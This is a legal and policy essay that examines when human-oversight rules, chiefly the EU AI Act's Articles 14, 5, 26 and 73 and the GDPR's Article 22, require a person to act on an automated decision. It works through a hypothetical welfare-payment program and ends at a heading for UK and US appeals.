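# Does regulation that demands human oversight specify when the human must act?

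## What is human oversight, and at what moments can a person act?

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can step in when the system goes wrong. The system might sort job applications, trade shares, stop benefit payments or select targets for a missile. It need not use artificial intelligence, since a government database with fixed rules can also make decisions about people. Legislators use oversight to address the risks that technical safeguards do not remove, and several laws now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

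The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules in EU institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that someone has to assign the job and train the person who does it. They judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

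These definitions do not specify when a person must act. The EDPS accepts that oversight can happen before deployment, in real time or in later audits, but regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because the person can still intervene before an output takes effect. Its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers measures "during and after" a system's operation. Gaube and colleagues want several layers of oversight at once: one person corrects single outputs as they appear, another watches for slow decline and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal obligations. Organisations could therefore each have "human oversight" in one of these senses while their people act at very different times.

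### The timings

In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency runs a program that compares claims with employers' wage records and stops payments to anyone who seems to earn too much. One claimant's employer has entered a yearly bonus as a monthly wage, so the program wrongly classes the claimant as over the income limit.

Under **prior approval**, the program can only propose the stop. The payment continues until a caseworker has opened the file and confirmed the stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a software version of this, in which a review pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to it.

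With an **objection window**, the program notifies the caseworker and stops the payment after five working days unless the caseworker objects. This and prior approval are both forms of pre-action veto, and they may look almost identical on the screen, with the same file and the same two buttons. But Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that they differ in kind. They discuss Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 scale of automation, where at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. On that scale, the step from 5 to 6 is one more increment of machine authority. For Baum and Laux, an approval requirement is a gate that the action cannot pass without a person, while a veto is a switch that a person may or may not throw.

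Prior approval also varies in how much it leaves the person to decide. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes between a human who deliberates about a target before any attack, a human who chooses from a program's list of targets, and a human who approves the program's own choice. All three require a person's decision before an attack, but the person who approves the program's choice has the least part in making it.

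**Concurrent intervention** happens while the system runs. A supervisor watches the agency's nightly run, notices that the program has stopped 900 payments in an hour instead of the usual 40, and halts it. This protects the claimants whose files the program has not yet reached, but those already processed need a separate correction.

**After-the-fact review** begins once the stop has taken effect. The claimant complains, or an auditor selects the file in a sample (the EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example rate). A caseworker can then restore the payment with arrears, compensate the claimant for other losses, or have the program corrected so that it stops misreading bonuses. Baum and Laux's term "asynchronous" oversight is narrower and covers only intervention aimed at future decisions. They also point out that elapsed time alone does not make a review asynchronous. If the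 agency holds every proposed stop until a Friday meeting, the reviewers still act before the stops take effect.

**Approval of the system** covers the whole program rather than a single case. In January the agency's director approved the program based on test results, without seeing this claimant's file or anyone else's. The agency may later defend the stop by claiming that "a human approved it", meaning the director. International law has a formal example in the weapons review, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) discusses. Before using a new weapon, a state examines whether it complies with the laws of war, which is a separate step from deciding on an attack.

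Some oversight falls between approving a system and controlling its individual actions. Suppose the director reads the complaints in June and raises the income threshold, but nobody reviews any individual stop. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory oversight, because the director sets the limits within which the program decides and can revise them in light of results. They think it may remain workable for systems that act too fast for anyone to follow.

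### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature describes these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop. Human Rights Watch gives the classic version, for robotic weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it can do both without a command, but an operator can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. In terms of timing, "in" corresponds to prior approval, "on" to an objection window or concurrent intervention, and "out" to no control over the individual action, although somebody may have approved the system.

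Even in that version, the boundaries between categories aren't fixed. Human Rights Watch classes some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

Outside the weapons debate, the meanings of these phrases have shifted further. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces their definitions. The guidelines define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group considered in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This is weaker than requiring a human command. The caseworker with a five-day objection window can intervene in every case, so on a literal reading the caseworker is in the loop under the expert group's definition but on the loop under Human Rights Watch's.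 The group's "on the loop" also includes intervention during the design cycle, before the system has done anything. The guidelines add "human-in-command", which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises as high-level supervision of the system, and this is closer to control over the system than over its separate actions.

*Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes another variant, "human-over-the-loop", in which a supervisor can take over when something unexpected happens. Its everyday example is satellite navigation. Its example of "human-out-of-the-loop" is a recommendation engine. But the customer can still refuse the recommended product, as the PDPC notes, so the label depends on whose decision is being considered.

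"On the loop" can also mean review long after the event. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the term to tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on the answers. "In the loop" can mean the same thing. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, describes a human in the content moderation "loop" when staff review a platform's automated decision only afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to governance.

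Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the confusion over human oversight to several traditions that have merged. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person whose responses help to train the model. Each role suggests a different moment to act. A pilot acts during the flight and an authorising officer before the strike, while a person who labels training data may never take part in a live decision.

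Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for cases where no output can occur without the human. They also conclude that oversight proper is always "on the loop", since a person who must click for the process to finish is part of the process. The same person may hold both roles, but clicking "approve" does not by itself make anyone an overseer. This is a useful warning against treating routine approval as oversight, but the definition is too narrow for comparing rules because it would exclude prior approval. Mitchell and colleagues are surely right to treat giving permission as part of what overseers of AI agents now do. The European standards bodies are still working on common terms, in a draft part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* on human oversight.

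### Power, duty and silence

A rule can put a person in a position to act at the right moment without requiring them to act. It gives a **power** if it requires only that the person be able to act, and imposes a **duty** if it requires them to act. In the benefit case, "caseworkers may cancel a stop" is a power, and "a caseworker shall examine every stop within two days" is a duty. A duty can apply to different steps. A caseworker whose only duty is to examine the file may still leave a stop in place when it rests on a wage error, unless the rule also requires them to cancel such stops.

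The EDPS describes a Polish case that shows why the authority to intervene may not be enough on its own. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads and lacked clear guidelines on when and how to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS therefore includes in its checklist the question of whether operators can halt the entire system ("stop-the-line" authority) without fear of reprisal.

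A formal duty to review can also fail in practice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make review ineffective even when no manager is pushing for speed.

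A caseworker who reads the file and decides to let the stop proceed produces the same outcome as one who is absent. Baum and Laux insist that watching without intervening still has value, because the person would have caught a defective decision. But an outsider can tell the two caseworkers apart only if the rule requires some trace of the review, such as a recorded decision.

A system's **default on silence** is what it does when the person does not respond, as when the caseworker is absent. It may proceed, wait or stop. The defaults for the benefit program are as follows.

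| Timing | If the person stays silent | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The payment continues | In the loop |
| Objection window | The payment stops when the window closes | On the loop, sometimes in the loop |
| Concurrent intervention | The program goes on stopping payments | On the loop |
| After-the-fact review | The stop stands | On the loop, sometimes in the loop |
| Approval of the system | The program never enters use | In command, or out of the loop |

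Waiting is not always the safe default. If the program granted benefits instead of stopping them and needed a caseworker's approval first, the claimant would have nothing to live on while the caseworker was absent.

Interventions can also be temporary by design, which is how Herrmann (2026) treats them in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. For example, a driver interrupts automatic parking while a group of small children walks past, and the car then continues. For decisions about individual cases, the scheme includes a rejection after which decision-making resumes once new information arrives or a deadline passes. A supervisor who halts the benefit program at midnight therefore needs to know whether it will start again at six.

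### How harm hardens with time

How much the moment matters depends on how much harm a later correction can repair. Harm is *fully reversible* if correction restores the person's earlier position, and *compensable* if a loss remains but money makes up for it. It is *partly reversible* if correction and payment undo much of the harm but some of it lasts. It is *irreversible* if they leave all or most of it in place.

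A stopped payment can pass through all of these degrees. If the agency restores the money before any bill falls due, the claimant loses nothing. A few days later, the rent payment has bounced and the bank has charged a fee, which the agency can refund. After some months, the claimant may have lost the flat. Back payments will help to rent another one but will not restore the old home or a child's place at the nearby school. A claimant who could not afford medicine may suffer permanent injury. An official can restart the payments with a few keystrokes at every stage, so whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide to whether its harm can be.

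For a person to prevent the harm, a simple condition must hold:

*detection time + judgement time + action time < time to harm*

Time to harm runs from the start of the faulty action to the last moment when someone can still prevent its harm. The left-hand side follows the sequence that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They note that the delay between a warning sign and the failure limits what a timely intervention can achieve. If the sign reaches the overseer late, less time remains to assess the risk, decide and intervene.

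Suppose the program stops the payment on Monday at 9 a.m. and the landlord collects the rent on Thursday at 9 a.m., 72 hours later. A caseworker sees the list of stopped payments after 24 hours and needs another 24 to reach the file and recognise the error. The replacement payment takes 48 hours to arrive, which brings the total to 96 hours, so the rent payment bounces. If the transfer took four hours instead, the total would be 52 hours and the money would arrive before the rent was due, even though the caseworker worked no faster. The original 96 hours would still be soon enough to prevent an eviction several months away, so the same arrangement can meet the condition for one harm and fail it for another.

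The timings meet this condition in different ways. Prior approval holds back the action until a person approves it, which delays correct decisions as well as faulty ones. An objection window gives the person a fixed period in which to notice, judge and object. Whether concurrent intervention meets the condition depends on how fast the system acts. Baum and Laux cite a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. After-the-fact review can still prevent harm that occurs later than the action, as in the rent example. When the harm occurs at the same time as the action, review can only lead to repair or compensation. Even when the condition is met, oversight can fail if the overseer lacks adequate information or the authority to act on it.

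Four questions therefore apply to any rule that demands human oversight:

1. Who acts?
2. At what moment?
3. By power or by duty?
4. What happens if nobody acts?

A rule that "a qualified person shall oversee the program" gives a person some kind of duty, but it doesn't specify when they must act or what happens if they don't. Under the rule "No payment stops until a caseworker has confirmed the stop", a caseworker must confirm the stop before it takes effect, and the payment continues if the caseworker does nothing. But this rule doesn't require the caseworker to respond at all.

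## Does the EU AI Act say when the overseer must act?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, specifies in only a few places, mainly for biometric identification, when a human overseer must act. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but for most of them the companies and authorities that build and use a system decide when its overseer acts. The Act's main obligations concern these high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers systems embedded in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys.

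The benefit program needs one change to serve as a test case here. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A program that only compares a wage with a fixed limit may fall outside this definition. Suppose instead that the agency buys a model that has learned from past cases to predict which claimants earn too much, and that the model stops their payments. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so this one is high-risk.

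### Article 14 fixes a period but no moment

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". For the benefit program, that period may last for years. Several kinds of overseer would act within it: a caseworker who confirms each stop in advance, a caseworker who has five days to object, a supervisor who watches the nightly run, or an auditor who reads last month's stops while the program is still operating. Approval of the system is the only arrangement that clearly fails on its own. If the director signs off the program in January and nobody can step in afterwards, nobody oversees it during use.

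Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that if oversight must be effective and aim to prevent harm, a person who always intervenes only after the harm does not meet the standard, so detection, judgement and action must together take less time than the harm takes to occur. This is probably the best argument that Article 14 implies a deadline. But the same paragraph accepts minimising a risk as enough, and an agency could argue that quick repayment with arrears does that. The paragraph also concerns the risks of the system as a whole, so it would be hard to derive a time limit for one claimant's payment from it.

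Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Severity may well include how hard the harm is to undo, but the definition does not list this as a separate factor. Article 14(3) also does not specify when the overseer must act at a given level of risk. One provider could therefore require prior approval for a program that stops benefit payments, while another could choose an objection window for the same program, and neither would be obviously wrong.

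Article 14(4) then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Much of the list concerns understanding. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Points (d) and (e) cover the abilities to act.

Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These actions happen at different times. A caseworker who decides not to use the program for a claimant acts before there is any output. One who disregards a proposal to stop payments acts before it takes effect, and one who reverses a stop may act after the claimant has already missed a payment. Because the list uses "or", a provider that offers only reversal could at least argue that it complies. For an AI agent that acts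 in many steps, it may also be unclear which step counts as the output.

Point (e) covers concurrent intervention. The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Point (e) doesn't specify how soon after a warning the overseer must press the button, how long the halt may take, or what the system does if nobody presses it.

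Both points give the caseworker powers, but a caseworker who never uses them does not breach Article 14, because the article regulates how the provider designs and supplies the system. Bauer (2026) similarly argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that this ability is hard for a regulator to verify. An inspector can see that the agency assigned and trained a caseworker, but not whether the caseworker would catch a wrong prediction.

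Article 14 only partly answers the four questions. The people the deployer assigns have the power to act at any time while the system is in use. But the article does not specify what happens if they do not respond, so the benefit program may keep stopping payments while its overseer is on holiday.

### Where the Act does fix a moment

Five provisions are more specific. Three concern remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database.

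| Provision | Who must act | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5): acting on a biometric match | At least two competent people | Before the deployer acts on the match | The deployer may not act on the match |
| Article 5(3): real-time identification by police in public places | A court or independent authority, at the request of the police | Before each use; in urgent cases, the police may start first and must ask within 24 hours | The police may not start, unless the case is urgent |
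| Article 26(10): later biometric searches by police | A court or administrative authority, at the request of the police | The police must ask before the search, or at most 48 hours later | The provision sets no default |
| Article 26(5): suspected risk | The deployer | Once it has reason to suspect the risk | The system keeps running |
| Article 73: serious incident | The provider | At most 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of the incident | The system keeps running |

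**Confirming a match.** Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate, whereas the stop button in Article 14(4) is a switch. It is also the only provision in Article 14 that determines what happens if an overseer does nothing. For example, if one of the two people is ill and nobody replaces them, the deployer has to wait.

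The two people check only that the face on the camera belongs to the person in the database. The decision to detain that person is separate. The provision also sets no minimum time for the check, so two officers who each glance at a pair of photographs for five seconds may formally satisfy it.

A large exception lifts the two-person requirement for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself, since the exception depends on a law. But in these fields a false match can easily lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The exception removes the need for separate verification by at least two people, but its wording leaves unclear whether one person must still check the match.

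**Authorising real-time identification.** Article 5 of the Act generally prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the Commission's reading, which allows limited exceptions subject to strict legal and procedural safeguards. One safeguard, in Article 5(3) (reproduced by Prighter), is that a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand, on a reasoned request. In duly justified urgent situations, the police may start without authorisation if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added prohibitions to Article 5 but did not change these time limits.

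The police have 24 hours to ask for authorisation, but that limit does not cover the time the judge takes to answer. Suppose the police begin scanning faces at a railway station at 9 a.m. on Monday because of an urgent threat. They send their request at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the judge refuses it at noon on Wednesday, after the cameras have run for 51 hours. The police can delete the recordings, but they cannot undo the detention of a traveller whom officers held in a cell on Monday night because of a false match.

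The judge also authorises the use of the system, not each match it produces, so the authorisation lies between approval of the system and prior approval of an action. Article 14(5) requires the check on each individual match, but national law can remove that requirement for police.

**Authorising later searches.** Police may also run a face through footage they already hold. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the rule for investigations targeting a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must request authorisation "ex ante, or without undue delay and no later than 48 hours" from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5(3), this rule has no urgency condition, so on its face police may search first and request authorisation afterwards in any case. It also does not specify when the 48 hours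 begin, although the natural reading is that they begin when the search starts. Police need no authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

If authorisation is refused, the police must immediately stop using the system and delete the linked personal data. An order to stop is effective when a camera is still scanning a station. But a search through stored footage may finish within minutes, so it may already be over by the time the police have to request authorisation. In that case, authorisation amounts to a review after the fact, with deletion as the remedy.

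Even when the authorisation comes late, Article 26(10) bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the basis of the system's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation takes a similar approach to automated decisions. Member states may also pass stricter laws, such as one requiring authorisation before every search.

Article 26(5) is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to stop using a system. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. The duty falls on the agency as an organisation, while Article 14(4) gives the power to intervene to the individual caseworker.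 The duty also concerns the whole system, so a supervisor who sees 900 stops in an hour instead of 40 has probably found a reason to suspend the program, but a caseworker who finds one misread bonus may not have.

A deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, but it must suspend use only when it has reason to suspect a risk. An agency that checks its figures once a month may therefore run a faulty program for weeks before the duty to suspend begins. The deployer must inform others "without undue delay", but the Act sets no time limit for the suspension itself. A deployer would still struggle to justify waiting.

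**Reporting a serious incident.** Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority immediately after establishing that the system caused it or was reasonably likely to have done so (European Commission, *Article 73*). Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has at most 15 days to report, 10 if someone died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. It can submit an incomplete report first if it needs more time for the details.

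These periods all start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the harm. The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Under the general limit, 22 days can therefore pass between awareness and official action without anyone missing a deadline.

The limits do not consistently follow irreversibility. An infrastructure incident, whose definition includes the word "irreversible", has a two-day limit, but a death is no less irreversible and has a 10-day limit. Perhaps the legislators were thinking of how quickly an infrastructure failure can spread.

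Nobody has to correct the original decision within these periods. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. This review of the system happens after the fact and mainly helps people the system has not yet harmed.

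### Who ends up choosing the timing

For all other high-risk systems, the choice falls first to the provider and then to the deployer. Before the system reaches the market, the provider identifies the oversight measures. It can build them into the system, describe them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's measures.

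For the benefit program, when a caseworker must act depends largely on the supplier's instructions. If they require a caseworker to confirm every stop, the supplier has fixed the timing and the agency has to follow it. If they require only "regular human review", the agency decides whether that means before each stop or once every two weeks. The software's design may already settle the timing, because a program without a queue for pending stops gives the agency no easy way to hold them back.

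An agency that develops the program for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it makes the whole choice itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists ways a buyer can also become a provider, such as putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

Claimants have no part in the choice and may never learn of it. The agency must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require it to say when, or whether, a caseworker looks at the result. The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This can limit how late a review is useful, because a claimant who discovers an error after eight months may find that the agency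 has lawfully deleted the record that would explain it.

### What guidelines and standards add

The most specific advice on timing comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), in a non-binding guideline on Article 14. The guideline grew out of a Spanish pilot "sandbox", in which companies try out compliance with the Act under supervision. It distinguishes human-in-the-loop ("ex ante") oversight, where a person validates each action before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop ("ex post") oversight, where the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends ex ante oversight, even when the volume of actions is high. It advises against relying on ex post oversight because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

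AESIA applies this to two invented cases. In one, a system proposes insulin doses for a patient's pump, and a doctor must validate or adjust each dose before the patient administers it. In the other, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official validates the amounts one by one. AESIA's reasons in the aid case are that the decision has a serious impact and does not have to be immediate. The second reason is doubtful for a family without income, which would wait three weeks if the official were away that long. The guideline sets no deadline for the official to respond.

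This position is much clearer than Article 14. It ties when the overseer must act to how hard the harm is to reverse, and it makes prior approval the norm for high-risk systems. It is less certain whether the law supports this position. Article 14(4)(d) lists reversing an output as a way to exercise oversight, which suggests that the legislators did not consider later correction inadequate in general. The guideline also acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many, but it does not explain how a deployer should reconcile that with its recommendation. Its two-part scheme does not separately provide for an objection window, although it requires a mechanism for immediate deactivation at either level.

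Under AESIA's guideline, the deployer chooses the level of autonomy and the provider builds the technical means. That gives the deployer more say than Article 14(3), under which the provider identifies the oversight measures even when the deployer carries them out. The guideline also suggests a "forced error" mode that the provider can include to test whether overseers are paying attention. In a test environment, the system deliberately proposes, say, a wrong dose, and the deployer checks whether the doctor notices. An agency could use such a test to learn something about its reviewers' judgement before relying on them, though probably less about how they perform at the end of a long day with 300 files.

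The European Commission has so far added little on timing. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Data Protection Report notes that, under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, to mean that a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class, but the quoted wording would apply even to a person with full authority. On the broader reading, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding prior human approval, so classification gives it no incentive to have the human act earlier.

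The Commission has yet to publish guidelines on the oversight requirement itself. The amended Article 96 instructs it to write guidelines for Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no date for them. A harmonised standard could matter more, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still in development when AESIA revised its guideline in December 2025. If the final standard contains a method for deciding when the overseer must act, many providers will probably adopt it, even though the law does not oblige them to.

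### Is the open wording a defect?

Legal scholars have been asking this since before the Act became law. Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on human oversight in the Commission's proposal has the subtitle "what, when and by whom?", and Melanie Fink has since examined what Article 14 leaves open. One argument against the open wording is that it gives little guidance to people who have to rely on it. A claimant whose payment stops cannot tell from Article 14 whether a caseworker should have read the file first. A market surveillance authority that finds an agency reviewing stopped payments once a month has no benchmark except the word "commensurate". The provider, which makes the first choice about oversight, has a commercial interest in a product that needs few staff to supervise it.

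Defenders of the wording can reply that a rule for all sectors must be flexible. Article 14 has to cover software that ranks job applicants, software that marks exams and AI inside medical devices. Prior approval suits a decision to stop someone's benefits, which can wait a few days, but it would not work for a safety component that has to react within a second. Concurrent intervention suits a process that runs for hours but makes little sense for a credit score produced almost instantly. Requiring humans to act at any single moment would be wrong for many of these systems, and a long list of moments would soon be out of date.

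Another argument against specifying when the overseer must act is that it may produce only the appearance of control. A caseworker who must approve 400 stops a day acts at the right time but may still approve the wrong ones. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians could have disagreed with the system before anyone acted on the diagnosis.

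These replies justify not setting a single moment for every system, but they do much less to justify having no timing rule at all. Article 73 also applies across sectors, yet legislators wrote graded deadlines into it. They could likewise have required each provider to specify when the overseer of its system must act and what the system does if the overseer doesn't respond. The people who know the system would then choose the timing, and deployers and authorities would have a definite requirement to check. Providers already have to tell deployers what the oversight measures are, so this would add little work. Such a rule would not cure automation bias, but it would help show whether the caseworker with 400 files can realistically read them in time.

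### When the rules start to apply

Most of these provisions do not bind anyone yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under Annex I. The EU justified the delay by citing late standards and guidance, and member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities.

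The authorisation rule in Article 5(3) has applied since 2 February 2025, along with the rest of the Act's chapter on prohibited practices. The two-person check in Article 14(5) and the 48-hour rule in Article 26(10) do not apply until December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report incidents, and the amendment did not postpone it. But that duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain which incidents a provider must report before then.

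Article 14 may never apply in full to some products. The amendment allows the Commission to limit the oversight requirement where EU product law already provides equivalent or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

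Older systems have even longer to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a high-risk system already on the market when the obligations begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The welfare agency could therefore buy its model in 2027 and run it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. A private bank with an equally old credit-scoring system might never have to comply if the system's design never changes significantly.

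## Must a person decide before an automated decision about someone takes effect?

For most decisions about credit, benefits, jobs, insurance and public services, the law lets an automated decision take effect before any person has decided. Most rules then give the person affected a right to ask for human review. Fewer rules require a person to decide first, mainly where a health insurer wants to refuse treatment or a government department expects a decision to have serious and lasting effects. Several of these rules also cover simple programs that fall outside the AI Act, so the benefit program can return to its original form, which only compares a wage with a fixed limit.

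### The GDPR: a right to ask for a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Examples include stopping a benefit and refusing an online loan application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

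Article 22 does not apply if a person makes a real decision before the outcome takes effect, because the decision is then not based solely on automated processing. Organisations can therefore involve a person beforehand, or rely on an exception and offer human intervention afterwards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not specify when the intervention happens, but people can hardly request it until they know about the decision. In practice, it is therefore a review after the fact, and the decision stands if nobody requests one.

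The benefit program would normally rely on a national law, which makes the right to human intervention less certain. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but does not expressly list human intervention among them, although a non-binding recital does. Whether a caseworker has to look at a stopped payment may therefore depend on the national law.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell the person what it has done about a request within one month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime. The agency could therefore reply within the one-month limit and still be almost four weeks too late for the claimant whose rent was due after 72 hours.

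### SCHUFA: when does the decision happen?

Whether a person acted before the decision depends on when the decision was made, which isn't always obvious. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in the SCHUFA case. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

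The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract (ruling quoted by Michalsons, a law firm). According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation of the score, which the lender usually doesn't have.

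Under the ruling, a decision can occur before a human signs it. Suppose SCHUFA calculates a score at 10:00 and a bank employee signs the refusal at 10:05. If the bank almost always follows low scores, the decision occurs at 10:00, before the employee acts. If the employee also considers the applicant's savings and sometimes lends despite a low score, the employee makes the decision at 10:05.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle on automated decisions. The prohibition applies even if nobody objects, although the article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could mean that people have to invoke it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply.

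MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the effect of a credit score depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. SCHUFA's scoring may therefore count as a decision because of what lenders do later, which SCHUFA may not be able to see. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to establish whether the score had been decisive, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it.

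The ruling concerns credit agencies, but its reasoning could also apply to benefits. If a private supplier calculated the probability that each claimant earned too much, and caseworkers stopped payments whenever it exceeded 80 per cent, a court could well find that the supplier's score was the decision. A caseworker's click on "confirm" would then come too late to count as prior human involvement.

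### The UK, Colorado and California: appeals

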